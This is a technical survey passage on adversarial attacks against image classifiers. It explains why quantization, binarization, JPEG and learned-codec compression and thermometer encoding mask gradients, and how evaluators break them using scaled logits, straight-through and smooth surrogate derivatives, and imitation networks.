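Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, presented robustness as another benefit of networks with binary weights and outputs. They suspected that what makes these networks hard to train would also make them hard to attack. The table shows the accuracy of their largest MNIST networks under a one-step attack, without adversarial training.

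| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 34% | 17% |
| Binarized | 89% | 83% | 78% |
| Binarized, with a learned scaling factor | 73% | 37% | 16% |

The scaling factor is a small number that multiplies the outputs of the hidden layers. Adding it made the binarized network about as vulnerable as the full-precision one. Galloway and colleagues warned that the unscaled network resembled defensive distillation, an earlier defense that masked gradients.

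Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, traced much of the apparent robustness to the last step of the computation. A classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities p. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the classifier assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, every entry of p − y is close to zero. Backpropagation starts from this vector, so no choice of derivative in earlier layers can restore the lost signal.

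Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit is larger by 120. The probability of the wrong class is then about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computer stores it as 0, and the whole gradient is 0. Multiplying both logits by 0.038 before applying softmax reduces the gap to 4.56 and raises the wrong class's probability to about 1%. This makes the gradient usable without changing the classifier's answer, because the order of the logits stays the same.

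The researchers tried two ways to choose this multiplier. The first sets the multiplier so that the singular values of the Jacobian from the image to the logits average 1, then lowers it if the classifier is still too certain. These singular values measure how much the Jacobian stretches different directions. The second picks the multiplier that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image. The next table compares ordinary PGD with the first method on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

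| Network | Binarized parts | PGD | PGD with scaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights and outputs | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | None | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Weights and outputs | 78.01% | 0.01% |

Standard checks had already pointed to masked gradients. Running PGD for more steps did not strengthen the attack, and adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled the binarized ones more often than PGD did. Even with twenty random restarts, PGD left the fully binarized VGG-16 with 59.26% accuracy.

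Attackers can also avoid using the gradient of the loss. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, designed an attack that searches over the network's discrete values. Gupta and Ajanthan found that this attack did not scale to deep networks, and that even on a small MNIST network, PGD with scaled logits changed the network's answer more often.

Scaling made little difference to adversarially trained networks. It lowered a full-precision ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.73% to 47.17% and a binary-weight version's from 41.34% to 40.76%. The remaining robustness came from adversarial training, and the binarized network was less robust.

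### Why errors compound across layers

Rounding the outputs of hidden layers can make a network more fragile. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with one gradient step at 8/255, using the straight-through estimator for the rounded layers. Accuracy under the attack was 39.3% at full precision, 30.2% at 5 bits and 14.1% at 3 bits. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.8% to 92.8%.

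Reducing bit depth can amplify an attack's perturbation because values that cross a rounding threshold jump by a whole level. After the first layer, 3-bit rounding brought the activations for clean and attacked images closer together when ε was small but moved them farther apart when ε exceeded 3/255. Later layers enlarge the difference, which pushes more values across a threshold. Lin and colleagues found that this amplification was worse with fewer bits.

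They proposed a training penalty that discourages layers from enlarging differences between inputs. It raised accuracy under a one-step attack to 51.3% at 3 bits and 49.1% at full precision. An attack with more steps might lower these figures considerably.

Errors from the substituted derivatives also accumulate across layers. When a defense rounds only the image, the attacker replaces one Jacobian, and the gradient through the classifier is exact. When it rounds every layer's activations, each layer passes an already inaccurate gradient to the one before it. Suppose each substitution gives a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the correct one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If the errors are independent, the similarity falls to about 0.35 after ten layers and 0.12 after twenty.

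Canceling the gradient where a neuron's input is far from its threshold avoids some of these errors but loses information. If half the neurons in each layer pass the gradient on, only about one in a thousand paths through ten layers carries a gradient.

Compounding errors did not protect the binarized networks in practice. Gupta and Ajanthan scaled the logits and reduced the accuracy of fully binarized networks, including one with 121 layers, to below 0.5%.

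### A quantizer inside an autoencoder

*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic et al., 2020) compares an identity derivative with a smooth one for the same quantizer. The defense puts an autoencoder in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The encoder compares each 4×4 patch with 500 stored patterns, keeps the 50 strongest matches, drops 95% of these at random, and quantizes the rest.

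Let a be the strength of a match and s the sum of the absolute values in the pattern. The quantizer outputs 0 if |a| is less than 3εs. Otherwise, it outputs +s if a is positive and −s if a is negative. An attacker can change a by at most εs, which is too little to turn +s into −s.

This quantizer is far from the identity. At ε = 8/255, the threshold is 0.094s, so a match just above it becomes more than ten times larger. The smooth surrogate is

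ĥ(a) = (s/2) · [tanh((a − 3εs)/σ) + tanh((a + 3εs)/σ)]

where σ sets how gradual the two jumps are. Its derivative is largest near the thresholds, where a small change can alter the output.

All the attacks in the table use PGD. The white-box attacks, which work directly on the defended model, use EOT with 40 random draws per step.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.06% |
| Identity for the whole autoencoder | 79.48% |
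| Identity for the quantizer only | 63.72% |
| Smooth surrogate for the quantizer only | 61.28% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained classifier | 57.76% |
| Transfer from a modified copy of the defense | 39.53% |

Switching between the identity and the smooth surrogate changed accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. Applying the identity to the whole autoencoder failed because the decoder was trained to help the classifier, not to reproduce the image, so its output has the same shape as the input but does not have to resemble it. When Bakiskan and colleagues trained the decoder to reproduce the image, the same attack reduced accuracy to 30.01%.

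They used this fact to build their strongest attack. They made a copy of the defense with a decoder trained to reproduce the image, removed the quantizer from the copy, and attacked it with the identity in place of the whole autoencoder. The resulting images reduced the original defense's accuracy to 39.53%. Even images made for an unrelated classifier worked better than the white-box attacks, which is a sign of masked gradients.

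Most of the robustness that the quantizer appeared to add came from masking. Compared with a version of the defense without it, the quantizer raised accuracy from 38.48% to 61.28% under the white-box attack, but only from 37.95% to 39.53% under the strongest transfer attack.

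## JPEG and learned image compression

JPEG also blocks gradients by rounding. It first rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern rather than the pixel values. An attacker can use the identity's derivative for the whole process or for the rounding step alone. Attackers have a similar choice with learned codecs, which compress images with neural networks.

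### How JPEG compresses an image

A codec is a program that compresses and decompresses data. When a codec serves as a defense, g compresses the image and immediately decompresses it. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, describe JPEG's steps:

1. **Color conversion.** JPEG turns each pixel's red, green and blue values into a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two color values, Cb and Cr.
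2. **Chroma subsampling.** It replaces each 2×2 square of color values with their mean, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in color.
3. **Cosine transform.** It splits each channel into 8×8 blocks and rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient is the strength of one wave pattern, and the patterns range from a uniform block to a fine checkerboard.
4. **Division and rounding.** It divides each coefficient by an entry in a table and rounds the result to a whole number.
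5. **Decoding.** It multiplies by the same table entries, inverts the cosine transform, enlarges the color channels and converts back to red, green and blue.

At quality 50, the brightness table's entries range from 10 to 121, with larger entries for finer patterns. Quality 25 doubles the entries and quality 75 halves them.

For example, in one pattern, brightness completes one cycle from left to right across the block. The pattern's table entry is 10 at quality 50 and 20 at quality 25. A coefficient of 6 means that brightness rises and falls by about one level out of 255. At quality 25, JPEG computes 6/20 = 0.3, rounds this to 0 and decodes 0 × 20 = 0, so the pattern disappears.

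An attacker who changes each pixel by at most one level can raise the coefficient to 13. JPEG then computes 13/20 = 0.65, rounds this to 1 and decodes the coefficient as 20. The next table shows the same change at other quality settings.

| Quality | Table entry | Decoded value for 6 | Decoded value for 13 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | – | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
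| 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Quality 50 erases the attacker's change, and quality 25 nearly triples it.

### Early evidence for JPEG as a defense

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that almost all image classification datasets consist of JPEG images. They suspected that an attack moves an image away from anything JPEG would produce, and that compressing it again might move it back. To test this, they took an ImageNet classifier that was 58% accurate on clean images, attacked it with one gradient-sign step, and compressed the resulting images at JPEG quality 75.

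| Size of attack | Accuracy before compression | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Compression reversed most of the damage from the smallest attack but much less from the larger ones. Adding JPEG's pixel changes in shuffled positions instead lowered accuracy at 1/255 to 7%, so the benefit did not come from adding noise.

Neither this attack nor the tests by Guo and colleagues accounted for the compression step. An attacker who knows about the codec needs a derivative for it.

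### Three ways to differentiate JPEG

The simplest choice is to treat the whole codec as the identity in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this attack as a successful use of the straight-through estimator, and justifies it on the grounds that JPEG's output is close to its input.

A narrower substitution uses the identity's derivative only for the rounding step and differentiates every other step exactly. Let v hold the 64 brightness values of a block. Leaving out a constant shift, the codec computes

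v′ = Tᵀ Q round(Q⁻¹ T v)

Here T is the matrix of the cosine transform, and Q is a diagonal matrix of table entries. The transform only rotates the 64-dimensional space (possibly with a reflection), so its inverse is its transpose Tᵀ. If the derivative of rounding is set to 1, the Jacobian is

J = Tᵀ Q Q⁻¹ T = TᵀT = I

The table entries cancel, so for brightness the two substitutions give the same Jacobian at every quality setting. They differ only in two other places:

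- **Color.** Chroma subsampling has an exact derivative, which averages the gradient over each 2×2 square. Suppose the classifier's gradient favors raising Cr in one pixel and lowering it equally in the next. Subsampling would cancel this change. The identity for the whole codec still proposes it, but the identity at the rounding step doesn't.
- **Clipping.** Decoding can produce values below 0 or above 255, which JPEG clips. The exact derivative of clipping is 0 for these values, whereas the identity for the whole codec uses 1.

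Shin and Song replaced rounding with a smooth surrogate instead:

r(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

Its slope is 3(x − round(x))², which is 0 when x is a whole number and rises to 0.75 halfway between two whole numbers. The average slope is

∫ 3t² dt from −½ to ½ = 0.25

True rounding and the cubic both rise by 1 on average when x rises by 1. Only a quarter of the cubic's rise comes from its slope. The rest comes from jumps of 0.75 at the halfway points between integers, which the derivative leaves out.

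PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a gradient that is four times too small makes no difference. The cubic can still affect the attack because it gives a large weight to coefficients near a rounding threshold and almost no weight to those near a whole number. Mixing 64 differently weighted coefficients back into pixels can change the sign of a pixel's gradient.

This weighting is a problem if JPEG has already compressed the image with the same table and block positions. Without pixel rounding, every coefficient would then be a whole multiple of its table entry, so every slope would be 0 and the attack couldn't start. In practice, storing the decoded pixels as whole numbers shifts each coefficient by about 0.3. For a table entry of 10, this gives a slope of about 0.0025, a hundredth of the average. For an entry of 99, the slope is about a hundred times smaller than that, so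 the coarsest patterns dominate the gradient. Starting from a random point mostly avoids the problem, as does resizing the image, which moves the block boundaries.

Another smooth surrogate is x − sin(2πx)/2π. Its slope is also 0 at whole numbers, but it averages 1 because the function has no jumps.

| Derivative | At a whole number | A quarter of the way to the next | Halfway | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
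| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In a thesis on JPEG and neural networks, Reich applied BPDA to the rounding and clipping steps and found smooth approximations more effective than a constant derivative of 1. Surrogates that work for attacks may still be poor for training. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) compared classifiers trained with a JPEG step inside them and found that the cubic surrogate, the straight-through estimator and added uniform noise all made performance worse.

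### Patterns that the attacker cannot change

A derivative of 1 is misleading for patterns that JPEG removes completely. At quality 25, the finest brightness pattern has a table entry of 198, so a coefficient of 0 stays at 0 unless the attacker moves it by at least 99. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to four levels, which can move this coefficient by at most about 26.

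The same calculation for all 64 brightness patterns shows that for 44 of them, an attacker within the budget cannot change JPEG's output if the coefficient starts at 0. Many coefficients do start near 0, because most parts of a photograph contain little fine detail. For these patterns, JPEG behaves like the ideal purifier described earlier.

The identity backward pass gives these patterns full weight, so the attacker wastes part of the perturbation budget on changes that JPEG erases. The cubic's slope is close to 0 for coefficients near 0, which leaves more of the budget for patterns that can change. Changing only the 20 patterns that the attacker can change can still be enough to fool a classifier.

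### Attacking several quality settings at once

Shin and Song tested the cubic surrogate on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. Their attack took ten gradient-sign steps toward a chosen wrong label. They used the surrogate in both the forward and backward passes during the search, then tested the resulting images with a real JPEG encoder. The substitution works fairly well because the cubic stays within 0.125 of true rounding. The table shows how often the classifier assigned the chosen label at a perturbation budget of 7/255.

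| JPEG setting used in the attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four settings | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Ignoring the codec made the attack almost useless at quality 25. Attacking through the surrogate worked only near the quality the attack targeted. An attack targeting quality 75 with a budget of 9/255 likewise succeeded 94.6% of the time at quality 75 but only 6.0% at quality 50.

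The coefficient in the worked example shows one reason for this. Raising it from 6 to 13 changes the decoded value by 20 at quality 25 but has no effect at quality 50. An attack on a single quality setting can rely on many such jumps, which occur at different coefficient values when the quantization table changes.

To make an attack that works at every setting, Shin and Song averaged the gradients from four models: one without JPEG and one for each of the three quality levels. They gave more weight to the models the attack had made less progress against. At quality 25, the combined attack succeeded 69.1% of the time, more often than the attack designed for that setting. With a budget of 9/255, it succeeded 82.9% of the time at the same quality.

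Their surrogate is less accurate at very low quality because it leaves out some of JPEG's limits. At quality 10, for example, scaling the table would raise its largest entry from 121 to 605, but standard JPEG caps entries at 255. *Differentiable JPEG* (2024) adds this cap, the rounding down of table entries, and the clipping of pixel values. On average, its output is 3.47 decibels closer to real JPEG than the best earlier surrogate's, which corresponds to reducing the mean squared error by a factor of about 2.2. For strong compression, the improvement reaches 9.51 decibels, a factor of about 9.

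### Six codecs under attack

In a learned codec, an encoder network turns an image into an array of numbers, the codec rounds them, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from the rounded numbers. The rounding blocks gradients, as in JPEG. An attacker can get around this by treating the whole codec as the identity in the backward pass, by computing a gradient through the codec's own networks, or by using a separate network that imitates the codec.

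In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared these attacks on JPEG and five learned codecs. They placed each codec in front of a ResNet-50 classifier and tested most attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They ran JPEG at quality 25, and its "own gradient" comes from Shin and Song's smooth relaxation. The imitation networks were U-Nets, a common design for image-to-image networks, trained to reproduce the codec's output on clean and noisy images.

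The table shows accuracy with a budget of 4/255. It leaves out the codec MRIC, which received fewer attacks. CRDR appears twice because it has an adjustable setting for realism.

| Codec | No attack | Attack ignores codec | Identity | Own gradient | Imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 18.70% | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 10.94% | 78.84% | 0.98% |
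| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 44.65% | 11.83% | 24.04% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 40.00% | 16.43% | 17.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 39.36% | 16.30% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 56.36% | 35.88% | 47.62% |

The JPEG results fit the calculation above, which used the same quality and budget. Using the identity backward pass makes the attack far stronger than ignoring the codec does, but using the smooth relaxation makes it stronger still, probably because the relaxation gives less weight to patterns that JPEG removes. Both attacks took ten steps.

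The imitation network's lead over the relaxation is harder to interpret because the attack using that network took 100 steps. When Räber and colleagues ran the relaxation for 400 steps on 5,000 images, accuracy behind JPEG fell to 0.26%. The number of steps therefore matters more here than the choice between the two derivatives.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) found a similar result in *DRIFT*, which used JPEG as a baseline for their own defense. At quality 50 and a budget of 4/255, attacks that ignored JPEG left a vision transformer with 35.45% accuracy and a ResNet with 41.27%. Forty steps of PGD with BPDA and EOT reduced accuracy to 0% on all four classifiers tested. JPEG isn't random, so EOT adds nothing and BPDA accounts for the difference. The reported percentages suggest a test set of only 189 images, but the result agrees with the much larger ETH Zürich study by Räber and colleagues.

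### When the identity beats the codec's own gradient

For Hyperprior, attacking with the identity backward pass reduced accuracy to 10.94%, while attacking with the codec's own gradient had no effect. Räber and colleagues checked whether that gradient contained useful information by replacing it with random noise. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 78.92% with the real gradient and 79.22% with noise. Even at 16/255, where an attacker should succeed easily, accuracy was still 77.84% with the real gradient.

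The paper concludes that Hyperprior masks its gradient, but it doesn't identify the step responsible. Rounding would mask the gradient if the backward pass used its true derivative of 0.

The identity backward pass avoids this problem. It also suits Hyperprior because, at the setting tested, the codec changes images little. Accuracy on clean images was 78.73% with Hyperprior, close to the 80.64% measured without a codec. An attack that did not account for the codec still lowered accuracy to 48.76%, which shows that many adversarial changes survived compression.

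### When the identity loses

HiFiC gives the opposite result. The identity backward pass left accuracy at 44.65%, while the codec's own gradient reduced it to 11.83% in the same number of steps.

HiFiC stores less of the image, and its decoder is trained to fill in plausible texture. If it compresses a tree heavily, the decoder may generate leaves that look real but differ from those in the photograph. An output pixel then depends on what the encoder stored about the surrounding area, and may change little or not at all when the same input pixel changes. The identity backward pass assumes that the two change by the same amount. HiFiC's own gradient accounts for how the encoder and decoder combine information from many pixels, and the result shows that its rounding step does not block this gradient.

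The imitation network also did worse than HiFiC's own gradient, even with ten times as many steps. At 16/255 the imitation network did better, reducing accuracy to 1.80%, compared with 3.08% for HiFiC's own gradient.

An evaluator can't tell in advance which derivative will work, and trying only the wrong one would have made either codec look much more robust than it is.

### Compressing an image repeatedly

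Some defenses compress and decompress an image many times. Räber and colleagues attacked a defense that used 50 rounds of JPEG, with a budget of 8/255. When they computed the gradient through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.92%, compared with 69.92% on clean images. When they computed it through only one round, accuracy fell to 7.10%. Accuracy with a single round of JPEG was 5.50% under the same attack, so the extra 49 rounds had mostly hidden the gradient.

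The cubic surrogate offers an explanation. If a coefficient is a distance t from the nearest whole number, one round moves it to t³, a second to t⁹ and a third to t²⁷. The average slope over k rounds is therefore

2 · (½)^(3ᵏ)

This is 0.25 for one round, about 0.004 for two and about 0.000000015 for three. The gradient vanishes because each round leaves the coefficients closer to whole numbers.

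The formula probably overstates the effect. An attack through five rounds still lowered accuracy to 43.56%, possibly because PGD can use the sign of a very small gradient. Using the identity for the rounding step avoids such small gradients, since for brightness the Jacobian of any number of rounds is still the identity matrix.

### Does realistic reconstruction add robustness?

Räber and colleagues argue that codecs with realistic output are truly harder to attack. They distinguish realism from distortion, which measures how far each decoded image is from its original. Realism measures how closely decoded images as a group resemble natural images, so a codec can score well on it even if it replaces the leaves on a tree with different ones.

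They give two reasons why realism might help. A classifier makes more mistakes on images with visible compression artifacts, because they look unlike its training images. Generated detail may also cover up adversarial changes.

CRDR and MRIC provide the best test because each can vary its realism within a single network. MRIC's accuracy at 4/255 was 26.68% with low realism and 39.00% with high realism. The CRDR experiments also varied the number of attack steps, using the codec's own gradient on 5,000 images.

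| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism also improves accuracy without an attack, which explains part of the gap. But among images that the classifier got right before the attack, it still got 31% right after 400 steps with high realism, compared with 17% with low realism. The results changed little after 200 steps, so running this attack for longer would probably not close the gap.

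Gradient masking could produce the same pattern, so Räber and colleagues looked for signs of it. They measured how much the loss varied around attacked images, because an irregular loss surface makes gradients unreliable. The standard deviation was 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism, so realism did not make the surface more irregular. However, both figures are about six times the 0.054 for the classifier alone, which suggests that CRDR masks gradients to some extent at either setting.

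They also attacked the high-realism codec using gradients from its lower-realism settings. At 8/255, the best of these reduced accuracy to 21.18%, compared with 23.92% for the codec's own gradient. The small difference supports their claim, though the test covers only one alternative source of gradients.

The comparison between Hyperprior and HiFiC is weaker evidence. HiFiC is more realistic and kept 11.83% accuracy under the best attack at 4/255, against 0.98% for Hyperprior. But the codecs also discard different amounts of the image, as their clean accuracies of 61.53% and 78.73% indicate.

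Realism did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues placed CRDR before eleven top-ranked ImageNet models from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every one. For the most robust model at 4/255, accuracy fell from 70.66% to 66.76%. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may remove features these models depend on, or that the models have adapted too closely to uncompressed images with PGD noise.

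The evidence supports a modest benefit for ordinary classifiers against the attacks tested. Against an attack with a budget of 16/255 and 400 steps, the high-realism version of CRDR kept only 1.30% accuracy. The evidence does not cover codecs based on diffusion models, which can be more realistic still.

### Protecting photographs from image generators

The same methods can protect people's photographs. The DreamBooth technique teaches an image generator to depict a particular person from as few as four photographs, which makes it useful for creating deepfakes. Adding adversarial changes to photographs before posting them can interfere with this training, but social networks usually compress uploaded images, which can remove the protection.

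*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) optimizes its image changes through a JPEG step, using the straight-through estimator for rounding. The attack varies the compression quality, starting at 95 and gradually extending the range down to 50.

Shin and Song made adversarial changes survive JPEG in 2017 by passing gradients through the compression step, and others then applied the idea to online images. In *TAFIM*, Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner (2021) trained a network to protect faces from manipulation software, using the sine surrogate for rounding and random quality settings from 1 to 99. They found that training at one fixed quality gave limited protection at others. In *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) combined a differentiable JPEG step with a U-Net that imitated the other processing on Facebook,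 WeChat and QQ, such as Facebook's enhancement filter.

Fardin and colleagues also claim that their gradient reflects which frequencies survive compression, so the optimizer moves the changes into coarse and medium patterns. The Jacobian derived above contradicts this. Dividing by a quantization table entry and then multiplying by it cancel out, so the gradient passes back at full strength for every pattern, including those that JPEG erases. Their description of the codec doesn't include chroma subsampling, so the same holds for color.

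With an identity backward pass, if JPEG erases a change to a fine pattern, the compressed image stays the same, and so does the part of the gradient that produced the change. The optimizer therefore keeps increasing the change until it crosses a rounding threshold or reaches the limit of the perturbation budget. The sine surrogate in *TAFIM* would reduce the gradient for such a pattern, because the surrogate's slope is close to 0 when the coefficient is close to 0.

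Fardin and colleagues report gradient norms of about 10⁹ at quality 90, 10⁷ at 75 and 10⁴ at 50, compared with exactly 0 for ordinary rounding, as evidence that the gradient passes through the JPEG step. They attribute the decrease to stronger compression. But the JPEG step's Jacobian is the same at every quality, so the decrease must come from the image generator's response to the compressed images or from a numerical problem. A numerical problem seems likely, since the loss rose only from 0.247 to 0.317 during the optimization.

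The experiments used four face photographs and measured protection by the generator's denoising loss, its error when removing noise from an image. They did not train DreamBooth on the protected photographs. MetaCloak-JPEG produced a higher loss than an earlier method, PhotoGuard, at all nine quality settings. Its lead fell from 0.212 at quality 100, where compression is weakest, to 0.016 at quality 60. The lead should have grown with stronger compression if resistance to JPEG were the main advantage.

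A simpler explanation is that MetaCloak-JPEG directly maximizes the denoising loss used to score it, while PhotoGuard maximizes a different quantity. Running MetaCloak-JPEG with and without the straight-through estimator would separate these effects, but Fardin and colleagues leave that experiment for future work.

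## Thermometer encoding, where the identity does not fit

Rounding and JPEG compression both return an image, so an attacker can pass the classifier's gradient back to the pixels unchanged. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of bits, and the attacker needs a rule for combining the gradients for those bits into one gradient for the pixel.

### From one value to ten bits

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed the encoding as a defense for image classifiers. With l levels, a pixel value x becomes l bits, and bit k is

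τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With l = 10, x = 0.66 exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. As x rises, the 1s extend to the right like the liquid in a thermometer. A workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* swaps the 0s and 1s, which gives 0000001111 for the same value.

The more common one-hot code sets a single bit to 1 and the rest to 0, which hides how far apart two values are. The one-hot code for 0.66 differs in two bits from both the code for 0.75 and the code for 0.05. The thermometer codes for the same pairs differ in one bit and six bits, respectively. In most of the experiments by Buckman and colleagues, thermometer codes resisted attacks better than one-hot codes.

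### Breaking the linear response

Thermometer encoding starts from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which is that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes add up. Networks built from more nonlinear neurons had resisted attacks better, but they were hard to train and less accurate on clean images. Buckman and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, put the nonlinearity in front of the network instead.

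An ordinary network multiplies x by a weight, so the pixel's contribution to a neuron is a straight line in x. With the encoding, each bit has its own weight, and the contribution is the sum of the weights of the bits that are on. Training can make this sum any step function of x, including one that rises and then falls. Rounding alone does not allow this, because a rounded value still has only one weight. The encoding therefore changes the model even with 256 levels, which preserve everything in a standard 8-bit image. At the usual 16 levels, it increased the CIFAR-10 network's parameter count by only 0.08%, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the results.

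However, the linear explanation depends on adding up changes across pixels, and the encoding does not prevent that. With 16 levels, the thresholds are 0.0625 apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move a value anywhere within a range 0.062 wide, which contains at most one threshold. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the attacker can move about 93% of them across a threshold.

Suppose a linear classifier reads the bits, and every bit's weight has size m/16, with any pattern of signs. Flipping a reachable bit raises the loss about half the time, and the attacker leaves the other bits alone. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the loss rises by about

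3,072 × 0.93 × ½ × m/16 ≈ 89m

Without the encoding, the attacker gained about 95m against a linear classifier with weights of size m. Making the response to each pixel irregular therefore barely reduces the attacker's gain in this model.

### An attack on discrete inputs

Ordinary PGD cannot be used directly because the encoding is not differentiable, so Buckman and colleagues designed two other attacks. Discrete gradient ascent follows the classifier's gradient with respect to the bits, but moves every pixel to a valid code at each step. Logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA) gives the classifier a weighted mix of codes during the search and chooses the nearest valid code at the end. For example, a mix of 60% 1111110000 and 40% 1111111000 has a seventh bit of 0.4.

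LS-PGA was always the stronger of the two. The CIFAR-10 tests in the workshop version ran it for seven steps, with one random restart and a budget of 0.031. Buckman and colleagues also used it for adversarial training.

They reported that the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. The two CIFAR-10 figures come from different attacks, PGD on the ordinary models and LS-PGA on the encoded ones, so a weaker attack on the encoded models could produce an apparent gain.

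### A surrogate for each bit

With ten levels, the classifier's gradient has ten entries, g₁ to g₁₀, for each pixel value, and the identity does not combine them into one. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a standard Python library of attacks and defenses, uses the identity as the default derivative for every preprocessor in its *art.defences.preprocessor* module. An evaluator has to override it for an encoding that changes the input's shape.

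Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a smooth surrogate for each bit:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66 and l = 10, the surrogate's ten values are

0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0, 0

If x rises slightly, the first six values rise by the same amount and the last four stay at 0. The derivative is therefore 1 for each bit that is on and 0 for each bit that is off. The chain rule multiplies each gradient by its bit's derivative and adds up the results:

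∂L/∂x ≈ sum of gₖ over all k with x > k/l

For x = 0.66, this is g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ + g₅ + g₆.

The paper states that rounding the surrogate down gives the real code, τ(x)ₖ = floor(τ̂(x)ₖ). This must be a slip, because rounding the ten values above down gives 0000000000, while rounding them up gives the correct code, 1111110000. The formula should have a ceiling in place of the floor. The error does not affect the attack as described, because the attack uses the real encoding in the forward pass and only the surrogate's derivative in the backward pass.

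### The bit that the gradient leaves out

Raising x from 0.66 past 0.7 would switch on the seventh bit, but the sum omits g₇. It includes g₁ to g₅, although no small change to x can switch those bits off.

Suppose the first seven gradients are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5 and 0.8. The next table applies them to three pixel values with a budget of 0.031. The attacker raises the value if the gradient is positive and lowers it if the gradient is negative.

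| Value | Change within reach | Effect on the loss | Surrogate's gradient | Ten times the nearest bit's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Switch bit 6 off | +0.5 | −0.2 | −5 |
| 0.68 | Switch bit 7 on | +0.8 | −0.2 | +8 |
| 0.08 | Switch bit 1 on | +0.2 | 0 | +2 |

The values 0.62 and 0.68 have the same code, so the surrogate gives them the same gradient. Lowering the first is correct, but lowering the second changes nothing, and the attacker misses the larger gain. At 0.08 no bits are on, so the gradient is 0 and PGD does not change the value.

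The alternative in the last column gets all three right. It comes from the dithering argument used for rounding. If we add uniform noise as wide as the gap between levels to x, the probability that a bit is on rises steadily from 0 to 1 around its threshold. Only the bit with the nearest threshold has a nonzero slope, and that slope is l. The attacker would use l times that bit's gradient, whether the bit is on or off.

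The cruder surrogate can still work across a whole image. Even if the bits' gradients were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the sum of six would have the same sign as any given one of them about 63% of the time. It would match the sign of a seventh bit, outside the sum, half the time. If half the reachable thresholds lie below their pixel values, about 57% of the moves would be correct. In *Prior Convictions*, about 60% correct signs were enough for a single step to fool a classifier on most images. Repeated steps also help, because a bit's gradient is added to the sum once the pixel value crosses its threshold, so the attacker can reverse a bad move.

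### What the surrogate attack found

Athalye and colleagues tested the encoding on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. They left out MNIST whenever a defense also claimed robustness on a larger dataset, so they did not check the small MNIST gain.

| Model | Attack | Budget ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 50% |
| Encoding alone | Surrogate | 0.015 | 1% |
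| Encoding alone | Surrogate | 0.031 | 0% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 80% |
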